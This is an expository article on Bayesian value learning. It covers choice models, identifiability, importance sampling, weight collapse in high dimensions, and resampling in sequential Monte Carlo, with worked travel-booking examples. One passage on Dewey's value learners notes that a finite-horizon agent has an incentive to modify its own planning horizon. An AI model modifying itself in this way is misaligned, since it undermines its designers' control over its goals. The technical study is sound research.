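# Approximate Bayesian inference and population-based search for learning human values

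## Learning values by weighing many candidate utility functions

Value learning is the task of working out what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, so that a machine can act on it. The usual way to represent what someone wants is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Nobody can observe this function directly, and choices are noisy and incomplete evidence about it. One approach is therefore to keep many candidate functions, weight each according to how well it predicts the person's choices, and revise the weights as more choices come in.

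Statisticians and economists call the problem preference elicitation, while machine learning researchers mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) connected the two literatures by treating inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. A reward function usually scores a single step, while a utility function scores the whole outcome, often by summing the rewards along the way. The distinction rarely matters for the inference, so we call a candidate function of either kind a utility hypothesis.

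### Dewey's pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to building extremely capable agents on reinforcement learning alone. Such an agent maximises expected reward, which is not the goal that people have, so it will often work against them. His alternative starts out not knowing its utility function. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place, quotes the core of the proposal: the agent receives "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one, given everything the agent has done and observed. It then acts on the expected value over the pool:

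$$EU(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{i}P(U_i\mid h)\,U_i(h)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $h$ is a complete history that might follow from it, and $U_i$ is the $i$-th utility function in the pool. The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one history, and the outer sum averages these averages over the histories.

The probability $P(U_i\mid h)$ depends on the future history, so the agent scores each future with the weights it would hold once that future had happened. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, explains why with the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone gives equal probability to "the customer wants it at home" and "the customer wants it at work", and it can look up the customer's location. Suppose delivering to the right address is worth 1, delivering to the wrong one is worth 0, and the lookup subtracts 0.1. Guessing then has an expected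 value of 0.5, while looking first and flying to the right address is worth 0.9. But a drone that kept its present weights of one half each when scoring the lookup would value the later delivery at 0.5 wherever it flew. Looking first would therefore score only 0.4, and the drone would never do it.

The same post describes value learners of this sort as "computationally unrealistic" and says they "do not play well with approximation". Its main objection is to the sum over futures. An agent that looks only $N$ steps ahead has a reason to modify itself so that it looks $N-1$ steps ahead at the next step, then $N-2$, and so on, because its present self cares about nothing past the original horizon. The sum over utility functions also needs an approximation when the pool is large, which is a separate problem with its own methods.

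Dewey's agent also needs someone to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function. For a system that learns from a person's choices, Bayes' rule and a model of how people choose provide that specification.

### Bayes' rule and the choice model

Let $D$ be the choices observed so far. Bayes' rule for utility hypotheses is

$$P(U_i\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid U_i)\,P(U_i)}{\sum_j P(D\mid U_j)\,P(U_j)}$$

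$P(U_i)$ is the prior, the weight of the hypothesis before any choices are observed. $P(D\mid U_i)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if $U_i$ were the person's utility function. The left-hand side is the posterior. In practice, one multiplies each old weight by its likelihood and divides by the total, so the weights again sum to one.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) sets out this approach for an expert acting in a known environment. It assumes that the expert follows a rule that does not change with time or experience. Given the utility function, the expert's choices are then independent, so the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of each choice, and a system can update after each choice and ignore their order. The assumption fails for someone who is still finding out what they like. The paper also leaves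 room for judgement in the prior. For instance, where most states of the world matter little to the person, it suggests a prior that favours rewards near zero.

Dividing the posterior of one hypothesis by that of another gives

$$\frac{P(U_i\mid D)}{P(U_j\mid D)}=\frac{P(U_i)}{P(U_j)}\times\frac{P(D\mid U_i)}{P(D\mid U_j)}$$

and the denominator of Bayes' rule has dropped out. This is convenient, because with continuous parameters the denominator becomes an integral over every possible utility function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in general nobody can calculate the resulting posterior analytically. The sampling algorithms of Ramachandran and Amir need only the ratio.

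The likelihood is still missing. A utility function ranks the options, but it does not give the probability that a person picks the second-best one through haste or a misreading. A choice model supplies that probability. The most common is Boltzmann choice:

$$P(a\mid U,\mathcal{A})=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}\exp(\beta\,U(a'))}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options open to the person. The parameter $\beta$ sets how noisy the person is. At $\beta=0$ every option is equally likely and choices carry no information. As $\beta$ grows, the probability piles up on the best option. When actions have long-run consequences, $U(a)$ gives way to the quantity that reinforcement learning calls $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

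*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the Boltzmann model standard, nearly two decades after Ramachandran and Amir used it. This is partly because the model is customary and its algebra is easy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a better reason in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best available reward. Of all the choice distributions that fit this, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, which means roughly that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

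Often the evidence is a comparison: someone sees two options and says which is better. The usual model for this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(A\succ B\mid U)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(A))}{\exp(\beta\,U(A))+\exp(\beta\,U(B))}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(U(A)-U(B)))}$$

It is Boltzmann choice with two options, and only the difference in utility enters.

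Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to a surprising range of behaviour. They treat switching a robot off, for example, as a choice between a trajectory in which the robot carries on and one in which it stops and stays where it is. The options in a comparison are given, but to interpret a demonstration this way, the system must assume what else the person could have done. If it assumes wrongly, it may infer the wrong reward.

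### A travel assistant with five hypotheses

A small example will serve for the operations that follow. An assistant books trips for one person. It scores each trip for cheapness and for speed, both between 0 and 1, and assumes that the person's utility has the form

$$U_w(\text{trip})=w\times\text{cheapness}+(1-w)\times\text{speed}$$

with an unknown $w$. It holds five hypotheses, $w=0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7$ and $0.9$, each with a prior weight of 0.2, and it fixes the noise parameter at $\beta=5$.

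The person repeatedly chooses between a slow, cheap coach (cheapness 1, speed 0) and a fast, expensive train (cheapness 0, speed 1). Under hypothesis $w$, the coach has utility $w$ and the train has utility $1-w$, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person chooses the coach with probability $1/(1+\exp(-5(2w-1)))$.

| $w$ | Prior weight | Utility of coach | Utility of train | Probability of choosing the coach |
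|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.982 |

Before the first booking, the weighted average of the last column is 0.5, so the assistant cannot predict which option the person will choose.

How much the hypotheses' predictions differ depends on $\beta$. Under $w=0.9$ the coach has a probability of 0.982 at $\beta=5$ but only 0.690 at $\beta=1$, where the assistant would learn much less from one booking. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give $\beta$ its own prior and infer it together with the reward. The travel assistant example uses a fixed value to keep the arithmetic short.

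With more than two options, we use the Boltzmann formula to calculate the choice probabilities. Suppose we add a regional train with cheapness 0.6 and speed 0.6, which has utility 0.6 under every hypothesis. Under $w=0.7$, the probabilities become 0.574 for the coach, 0.348 for the regional train and 0.078 for the fast train. The coach is still about 7.4 times as likely as the fast train, because in this model the odds between two options don't depend on the other options.

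### Why a list of every hypothesis fails

With one parameter, the assistant could list its hypotheses on a grid. But people also care about comfort, train changes, departure time, emissions and luggage. With ten levels per parameter, a grid over $d$ parameters contains $10^d$ hypotheses, which is ten billion for ten parameters. A computer that checks a million hypotheses a second would take about three hours to process one booking with ten parameters and about three million years with twenty.

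A finer grid makes this worse, since halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by roughly $2^d$. Nearly all of the points are also wasted. If the bookings narrow each of ten parameters to three of its ten levels, only 59,049 of the ten billion points still matter, about six in every million.

A million checks a second is also unrealistic where actions have long-run consequences. To evaluate the likelihood of a single hypothesis, the system must first work out the best behaviour under that hypothesis, which Ramachandran and Amir say takes a lot of computation. Their hypotheses assign a separate reward to every state of the environment, and their test problems have from 10 to 1,000 states. With ten possible reward levels per state, the largest problem would need a grid of $10^{1000}$ points.

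For years, researchers dealt with this in practice by keeping $d$ small. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) observes that Bayesian methods typically handled only low-dimensional problems, often with rewards that were weighted sums of a few hand-made features. The travel assistant has this form. The approach works if someone has already guessed which features matter to the person, but for human values in general, finding those features is a large part of the problem.

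Some theoretical work sets this difficulty aside. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a learner with unlimited data and computation, and lists the problems this lets us ignore, including that of acting on a utility function before the inference has converged. A real assistant still faces that problem, since it has to book the next trip using what it has inferred so far.

### Different utility functions, the same behaviour

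Even unlimited data may not single out one utility function. If two utility functions give every observed choice the same probability, their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so by Bayes' rule their relative weight stays the same as in the prior, however many choices are observed. The utility function is then only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have several different reasons for doing the same thing.

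*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the task in 2000, already identified this problem as a key issue. The simplest example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any expert because every behaviour is optimal for it. A noisy choice model rules out this reward, since under Boltzmann choice a person with no preferences would choose at random, and people visibly do not. Other ambiguities remain. Adding the same constant to the utility of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every utility while halving $\beta$. The travel assistant avoids the second ambiguity because its two weights must sum to one and its $\beta$ is fixed.

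Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on how the system will use the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would generate in the limit, and let $g(R)$ be what one wants to compute from $R$, such as the best policy. The data suffice exactly when any two reward functions with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. If the task is to pick the best trip, for example, an unknown added constant is harmless because it doesn't change which trip is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited comparisons would reveal a reward function that leads to behaviour equivalent to that of the true one, even if the two functions differ.

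A case that fails the test is easy to construct. Suppose the travel assistant has a third feature, comfort, and every option so far has had equal speed and comfort scores. One hypothesis puts weight 0.4 on cheapness and 0.6 on speed, and another puts 0.4 on cheapness and 0.6 on comfort. Both assign the same probability to every past booking, so an assistant that began at even odds between them is still at even odds after a thousand bookings. The person must then choose between a cramped flight (speed 1, comfort 0) and a sleeper train (speed 0, comfort 1) at the same price. At $\beta=5$, the speed hypothesis gives the flight a probability of 0.953, and the comfort hypothesis gives it 0.047.

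A booking on a route where the fastest option is not the most comfortable would help to separate the hypotheses, which more bookings on the old routes cannot do. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which combining evidence from several environments reduced the ambiguity. Until such evidence arrives, a system that had kept only its best hypothesis would book the flight or the sleeper with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Ramachandran and Amir make the related point that the posterior typically has several separate peaks, so the highest one represents it poorly.

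### Operations on a finite set

The system therefore needs more than one hypothesis but cannot keep them all, so it keeps a finite set. Each hypothesis together with its weight is called a particle. The system revises the set as evidence comes in, mainly through six operations.

- Reweight: multiply each weight by the likelihood of the latest choice and rescale, after which the effective sample size measures how many particles still count.
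- Resample: draw a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, so that heavy hypotheses gain copies and light ones tend to disappear.
- Move: shift hypotheses to new parameter values by random steps that leave the posterior unchanged.
- Add: bring in a hypothesis that the starting set lacked, such as one with a term for comfort.
- Reject: discard a hypothesis whose predictions fall too far from what the person did, bearing in mind that the choice model is itself somewhat wrong and may be to blame.
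- Spread out: penalise or forbid hypotheses that lie too close together, so that the set keeps several explanations of the same behaviour.

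## Weighted samples and why they fail in many dimensions

Reweighting is the simplest of these operations, and a system may need little else if the utility function has only two or three parameters. With many parameters, however, reweighting soon leaves one particle with nearly all the weight. Most of the other operations are meant to prevent or repair this.

### Importance weighting

Draw $N$ hypotheses $U_1,\dots,U_N$ at random from the prior. Weight each one by the probability it gave to the observed choices $D$, and scale the weights so that they sum to one:

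$$\omega_i=\frac{P(D\mid U_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(D\mid U_j)}$$

The prior does not appear in this formula because the draws already follow it. A region with twice the prior probability receives about twice as many particles. Any average over the posterior then becomes a weighted sum,

$$E[f(U)\mid D]\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\,f(U_i)$$

where $f(U)$ might be the utility of a particular trip, or the probability that the person accepts it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It also works with draws from some other proposal distribution $q$, as long as one multiplies each weight by $P(U_i)/q(U_i)$ before scaling. The approximation becomes exact as $N$ goes to infinity, but the $N$ that gives a usable answer can be enormous.

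The travel assistant's five hypotheses form an even grid instead of a random sample, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose the person books the coach over the fast train twice. After each booking, the assistant multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of choosing the coach under that hypothesis, which ranges from 0.018 at $w=0.1$ to 0.982 at $w=0.9$, and then rescales the weights.

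| $w$ | Weight at the start | Weight after one coach booking | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.352 | 0.387 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.393 | 0.481 |

The average of $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.715 after the first booking and 0.768 after the second. The assistant's probability that the next booking will be the coach rises from 0.5 to 0.802 and then 0.876.

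The effective sample size summarises how evenly the particles share the weight:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i^2}$$

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the ESS lies between 1, when one particle has all the weight, and $N$, when all weights are equal. Here it falls from 5 to 3.12 after one booking and to 2.52 after two. If the second booking had been the fast train, the weights would have peaked at $w=0.5$ and the ESS would have been 2.88.

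Part of the fall in ESS reflects learning, since evidence ought to favour some hypotheses over others. But after ten coach bookings in a row, $w=0.9$ has a weight of 0.747, $w=0.7$ has 0.252, and the ESS is 1.61. That leaves the assistant with two particles to represent every value of $w$ that is still plausible, so it can't distinguish 0.85 from 0.95.

### Prior draws that miss the posterior

With more parameters, the particles may all miss the plausible region. Suppose that each of $d$ parameters has a uniform prior, and that the person's choices rule out only half of each parameter's range and leave the other half equally plausible. A draw from the prior then lands in the plausible region with probability $2^{-d}$.

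For $d=10$ this is 1 in 1,024, so a set of 1,000 particles has about a 38% chance of containing no plausible hypothesis. For $d=50$ it is about $10^{-15}$, and at a million draws a second, finding the first plausible hypothesis would take about 36 years on average. Random sampling therefore replaces the grid's $10^d$ points with about $2^d$ draws, which still grows exponentially with $d$. If the choices narrowed each parameter to a tenth of its range, sampling would need about $10^d$ draws, as many as the grid has points.

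The failure is easy to overlook because the weights still sum to one even when every particle explains the choices poorly. Under a Boltzmann choice model, no likelihood is exactly zero, so normalization gives most of the weight to the least bad particle.

### Why one particle takes nearly all the weight

Much of the theory of this collapse comes from weather forecasting, where a hypothesis is a possible state of the atmosphere. Forecasters track this state over time with a weighted set of hypotheses, called a particle filter. In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) analysed a single update. In their basic case, $N$ particles come from a Gaussian prior over $d$ quantities, and the filter receives one noisy measurement of each quantity. The measurement errors are independent, and no small group of measurements dominates the rest.

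The log-likelihood of a particle is then a sum of $d$ terms, one for each measurement. Across the particles, these sums are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The weights are exponentials of these sums, so a small difference in log-likelihood can become a large difference in weight.

For example, let the prior and the measurement errors both have variance 1. The log-likelihood then has an average variance of 2.5 per measurement, which gives a standard deviation of 5 for $d=10$ and about 16 for $d=100$. The largest of 1,000 normal draws typically exceeds the second largest by about 0.27 standard deviations. This gap gives the best particle about four times the weight of the next for $d=10$, and about seventy times for $d=100$. The gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{2\ln N}$ with the number of particles $N$. With a million particles it is still about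 0.19 standard deviations, which gives the best particle about twenty times the weight of the second for $d=100$.

Bengtsson and colleagues simulated this case with $d=10$, 50 and 100, and increased the number of particles as $d^{2.5}$, from 316 to 100,000. The largest weight still moved towards one. They also tried measurement errors with very heavy tails, which an earlier oceanography paper had proposed as a remedy. The weights still collapsed, though more slowly in one version. They attribute the collapse to the fact that the prior and the posterior barely overlap in many dimensions.

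Bengtsson and colleagues proved that the largest weight tends to one whenever $\ln N$ grows more slowly than $d^{1/3}$. They argued that in the Gaussian case this happens whenever $\ln N$ grows more slowly than $d$, and Bickel, Li and Bengtsson proved this up to a factor of $\ln d$ in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008). Bengtsson and colleagues also showed that the estimates converge in the Gaussian case when $\ln N$ grows faster than $d$. So the number of particles has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

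What matters more exactly is $\tau^2$, the variance of the log-likelihood across particles drawn from the prior. Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives the approximation

$$E\left[\frac{1}{\omega_{\max}}\right]\approx 1+\frac{\sqrt{2\ln N}}{\tau}$$

where $\omega_{\max}$ is the largest weight. To hold the last term at a fixed value $c$ as $\tau$ grows, one needs $N=\exp(c^2\tau^2/2)$. The approximation is valid only when that term is small, which means that the collapse is already well advanced. It therefore shows how fast $N$ must grow, but it can't tell anyone how many particles to use.

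In simulations with 1,000 particles and 160 dimensions, Snyder found that the largest weight was close to one in more than 400 of 1,000 updates. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder and colleagues, 2008) reports that a simple Gaussian problem with 200 dimensions needs at least $10^{11}$ particles.

The formula also needs the log-likelihood to be close to normally distributed across the particles. Slivinski and Snyder, in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, call this the hardest assumption to verify. The travel assistant example violates it. After one coach booking, the variance of the log-likelihood across its five particles is 2.28. Ten identical bookings multiply every log-likelihood by ten, and so the variance by a hundred, to 228. With $c=1$, the formula would then require more than $10^{49}$ particles, even though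 five already cover every hypothesis in the prior. The formula applies to problems in which many separate directions each contribute a little to the log-likelihood.

Two obvious repairs do not remove the need for exponentially many particles. One is to flatten the likelihood by raising it to a fixed power between 0 and 1, which for repeated choices is roughly like assuming a noisier person. Bickel and colleagues point out that this only rescales the variance, so their conclusion still holds. The other is to use the latest observation when deciding where to put the new particles. In a particle filter for weather forecasting, the particles move between updates because the weather changes, and the "optimal" proposal distribution moves them towards states that fit the new measurements. *Performance bounds for particle filters using the optimal proposal* shows that the number of particles needed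 still grows exponentially.

The second repair may not help with learning values, because in Snyder's example the gain comes entirely from random change between one observation and the next. Suppose the prior and measurement variances are 1 and there is no systematic drift. If each quantity also changes at random with variance 1, the optimal proposal reduces $\tau^2$ from 8 to about 0.9 per dimension. If nothing changes at random, both proposals give 2.5. A system that assumes a person's values are fixed would therefore gain nothing, while one that allows them to change at random could gain a lot.

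### How many particles are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived a more general answer that does not need Gaussian distributions. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the choices have changed the system's beliefs:

$$K=E_{\text{posterior}}\left[\ln\rho(U)\right],\qquad \rho(U)=\frac{P(U\mid D)}{P(U)}$$

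They show that about $e^K$ draws are both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided that $\ln\rho$ stays close to its average across the posterior. More precisely, with $N=e^{K+t}$ draws and exact values of $\rho$ as weights, the average error in estimating $E[f(U)\mid D]$ is at most

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P(\ln\rho(U)>K+t/2)}\right)$$

where $U$ is a draw from the posterior and $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ over the posterior. A similar bound holds for the scaled weights $\omega_i$. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make these bounds tight, so they are a poor guide to the error in any one application.

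The lower limit concerns a sample of $N=e^{K-t}$ draws. When $\ln\rho$ stays close to its average, the choices practically rule out the hypotheses for which $\ln\rho$ is at most $K-t/2$, leaving them with almost no posterior probability in total. But the weighted sample puts all its weight on these hypotheses with probability at least $1-e^{-t/2}$, which is above 99% for $t=10$.

In the example where each parameter loses half its range, $\rho$ equals $2^d$ everywhere in the surviving region, so $e^K=2^d$, which matches the direct count. In the Gaussian case with unit variances, $K$ averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ per dimension, which gives $e^K=2^{d/2}$. This helps explain the simulations of Bengtsson and colleagues.

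| Dimensions | Particles in the simulation | $e^K$ at the average $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 32 |
| 50 | about 17,700 | 34 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | $10^{15}$ |

The simulation had enough particles only in the first row. For 200 dimensions the same calculation gives about $10^{30}$, far more than the $10^{11}$ in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*. The smaller figure is a minimum taken from simulations, while $e^K$ draws are meant to give accurate estimates of every average, including the hardest to estimate. A collapsed sample can still give passable estimates of some quantities.

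A more traditional approach chooses $N$ so that the variance of the estimates is small. This criterion depends on the chi-squared divergence, which *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) compares with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it can require far more draws than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of simulating the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighting the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The variance criterion requires about 2.8 million draws, while $e^K$ is about 3,700.

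Estimating the probability of a rare possibility takes more particles. Suppose the assistant is estimating the probability that the person refuses to fly at all, and the true posterior probability is 1 in 1,000. An error of 0.001 would be harmless for most averages, but here it is as large as the quantity itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence in this case is the one for the posterior restricted to the rare hypotheses. If $\ln\rho$ has its usual value there, the restriction multiplies the number of particles needed by about 1,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this result with a necessary and sufficient condition, which closes the gap between Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper and lower bounds.

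### Nominal and effective dimension

A large number of parameters doesn't cause collapse by itself. If the choices depend on only three of a million parameters, two particles that agree on those three receive the same weight, even if they differ on all the others. The other 999,997 parameters keep their prior distribution.

In the Gaussian case we can measure how much the data constrain each direction in parameter space. Let $\lambda_j$ be the prior variance of the predicted measurement in direction $j$, divided by the variance of the measurement error. A direction with $\lambda_j=0$ has no effect on the weights. Slivinski and Snyder give the average variance of the log-likelihood as

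$$E[\tau^2]=\sum_j\lambda_j\left(1+\tfrac{3}{2}\lambda_j\right)$$

and the average divergence is $K=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\ln(1+\lambda_j)$. Bickel and colleagues define the effective dimension as $\sum_j\lambda_j$. They show that if this sum stays finite as one adds more and more directions, the weights do not collapse. If $\lambda_j=1/j$, the sum does go to infinity, but only as fast as $\ln d$, so collapse comes very slowly.

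| Directions that the data constrain, out of a million | $\lambda_j$ in each | Effective dimension | $e^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 297 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | $10^{217}$ |

In the first row, the data shrink the standard deviation of each of three parameters to a tenth of its prior value, and about a thousand particles are enough. In the last row, the data constrain each parameter only slightly, but together these constraints make the required number of particles impractically large. Weighted sampling therefore works with many parameters only if the total constraint is small, which weak evidence about each parameter does not guarantee.

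The name "effective dimension" is a little misleading, since three directions count as 297 in the first row. Bickel and colleagues recommend their definition only when the nonzero $\lambda_j$ are of similar size. Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder (2015), in *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us*, review several definitions and note that these really describe an "effective variance". They consider it unclear which definition will prove most useful.

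Under any definition, a low effective dimension makes it possible to search a low-dimensional subspace instead of the whole parameter space, but the remaining parameters can still matter. An assistant whose past bookings never showed whether the user prefers speed or comfort may have evenly spread sample weights, yet it still has to choose between the cramped flight and the sleeper train.

Morzfeld and colleagues also discuss how to avoid collapse when the effective dimension is high. Weather services routinely use the ensemble Kalman filter, with 50 to a few hundred ensemble members for hundreds of millions of variables. It relies partly on limiting each measurement's influence to nearby variables, and they support attempts to do the same in particle filters. If 50 parameters fell into ten unrelated groups of five, and the data halved each parameter's range, a separate weighted set for each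 group would need about 32 draws per hit instead of $10^{15}$. But this works only if each choice concerns a single group. A booking that trades price against speed and comfort depends on all three, so they can't be put in separate groups.

### What a yes-or-no answer can demand

Preference data often consist of comparisons with two possible answers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, which limits how fast the required number of particles can grow.

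By Bayes' rule, $\rho(U)=P(D\mid U)/P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the probability of the observed answers averaged over the prior. No likelihood exceeds 1, so $\rho(U)$ never exceeds $1/P(D)$, and therefore

$$K\leq\ln\frac{1}{P(D)}$$

Somewhat more than $1/P(D)$ particles are thus always enough. The average of $\ln(1/P(D))$ over all the answers a person might give is the entropy of the answers, which is at most $m\ln 2$, or $m$ bits, for $m$ binary answers. The average value of $K$ therefore corresponds to at most $2^m$ particles.

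In the average case, ten comparisons require at most about a thousand particles, whether the utility function has ten parameters or ten million. After fifty comparisons, the limit is about $10^{15}$. Individual cases can require more, because an unexpected answer is more informative. An answer that the system gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 could increase the required number a thousandfold.

Noise usually keeps the information well below one bit per answer. The travel assistant's first question has two equally likely answers, but the person sometimes chooses against their own preference, so the answer gives the assistant only 0.54 bits about $w$. At $\beta=1$ it would give 0.05 bits. Later answers tend to repeat part of what earlier ones revealed. For example, the two coach bookings together give 0.86 bits.

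This repetition slows the growth further when there are few parameters. If all the questions are about the same $d$ parameters, the uncertainty in each parameter eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The plausible region then shrinks as $m^{-d/2}$, so the required number of particles grows as $m^{d/2}$ instead of $2^m$. Ignoring constants, 100 answers require about 1,000 particles for three parameters and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

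So a short questionnaire is unlikely to cause collapse, but using the same fixed set of particles in an assistant for years probably would. Collapse happens sooner when each observation carries more information. A choice from 1,000 options can carry about 10 bits, and a 50-step demonstration with four possible actions at each step can carry 100.

### Why a high ESS is not proof

A low ESS reliably indicates that a few particles carry most of the weight. A high ESS is much weaker evidence that the sample is good, because the formula uses only the weights of the hypotheses in the set and doesn't account for any that the sample missed.

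Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample that is easy to restate in terms of preferences. Suppose a person answers twenty comparisons. The prior contains 1,048,577 equally likely hypotheses, and all but one of them treat every answer as a coin toss. The remaining hypothesis predicts all twenty answers with near certainty. Its likelihood is about $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times that of any other, so it has about half of the posterior probability, and the others share the rest.

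If the system draws 1,000 particles from the prior, the sample won't include the exceptional hypothesis about 99.9% of the time. All the weights are then equal, and the ESS is 1,000, its maximum. The system gives its prediction for the next answer a probability of 0.5, but the correct figure is 0.75 if the exceptional hypothesis is again nearly certain. Repeating the procedure as a check would almost certainly give the same wrong result.

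Even without such extreme cases, the ESS formula is only a stand-in for a comparison between the error of the weighted estimate and the variance of an estimate from $N$ direct draws from the posterior. Nobody can normally compute this comparison, because it requires knowing the right answer. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the derivation of the usual formula and concluded that it depends on too many assumptions to be even a reasonable approximation. One sign of this is that the formula gives the same number whatever one wants to estimate.

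Other diagnostics have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis examined a common test that passes once the variance estimated from the sample is small. They proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the test will probably have passed, however far apart the prior and posterior are. They proposed checking instead whether the largest weight's expected share of the total is below a threshold such as 0.01. In their coin example, this detected samples that were too small when the variance estimate was misleading. But it also fails on their counterexample, where no sampled weight is much larger than the others.

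The ESS also does not measure whether the particles differ from one another. Resampling makes all the weights equal, so the ESS returns to $N$ even if every particle is now a copy of the same hypothesis. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes an additional measure, the effective number of proposals, to detect a similar redundancy among the distributions from which a system draws its samples.

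## Resampling and moving the hypotheses

As choices accumulate, sequential Monte Carlo counters weight degeneracy by copying the particles that predict well and then moving the copies apart. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2020) presents it as a general method for approximating a sequence of distributions. In value learning, these distributions are the posteriors over a fixed utility function after one choice, after two, and so on.

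### One round of the algorithm

Start with $N$ hypotheses from the prior, each with weight $1/N$. After each new choice:

1. Reweight the particles.
2. Calculate the ESS. If it is above a threshold, often $N/2$, keep the set as it is and wait for the next choice.
3. Otherwise resample, so that all $N$ particles again have the weight $1/N$.
4. Rejuvenate, that is, apply the move operation to each particle.

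Step 2 includes a check because resampling adds random error and discards hypotheses, so it is worth doing only when the weights have become uneven.

After two coach bookings, the travel assistant had an ESS of 2.52, just above the threshold of 2.5 for five particles. A third coach booking lowers it to 2.24, so the assistant resamples. The weights are now 0.539 for $w=0.9$, 0.389 for $w=0.7$, 0.071 for $w=0.5$, 0.001 for $w=0.3$ and almost 0 for $w=0.1$.

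### Multinomial and systematic resampling

The simplest scheme, multinomial resampling, makes $N$ independent draws. Here $N=5$, and each draw has a 53.9% chance of picking $w=0.9$. There is about a 5% chance that all five draws pick the same hypothesis, which would leave the assistant certain of a value without good reason.

Systematic resampling uses a single random number. It lays the weights end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and $1/N$, and marks the points $u,\,u+1/N,\,u+2/N$ and so on. Each particle is copied once for every mark in its stretch of the line. With $u=0.1$, the marks are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the new set is two copies of $w=0.7$ and three of $w=0.9$. A particle with weight $\omega$ always receives $N\omega$ copies, rounded up or down, so here $w=0.9$ gets two or three copies and can never fill the whole set.

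Residual and stratified resampling are also common. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of $N\omega$ copies, then draws the remaining copies at random. Stratified resampling divides the line into $N$ equal intervals and marks an independent random point in each. All four schemes give each particle $N\omega$ copies on average, but they differ in how much the number varies. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove that residual and stratified resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling has no such guarantee, although it usually performs about as well as residual and stratified resampling.

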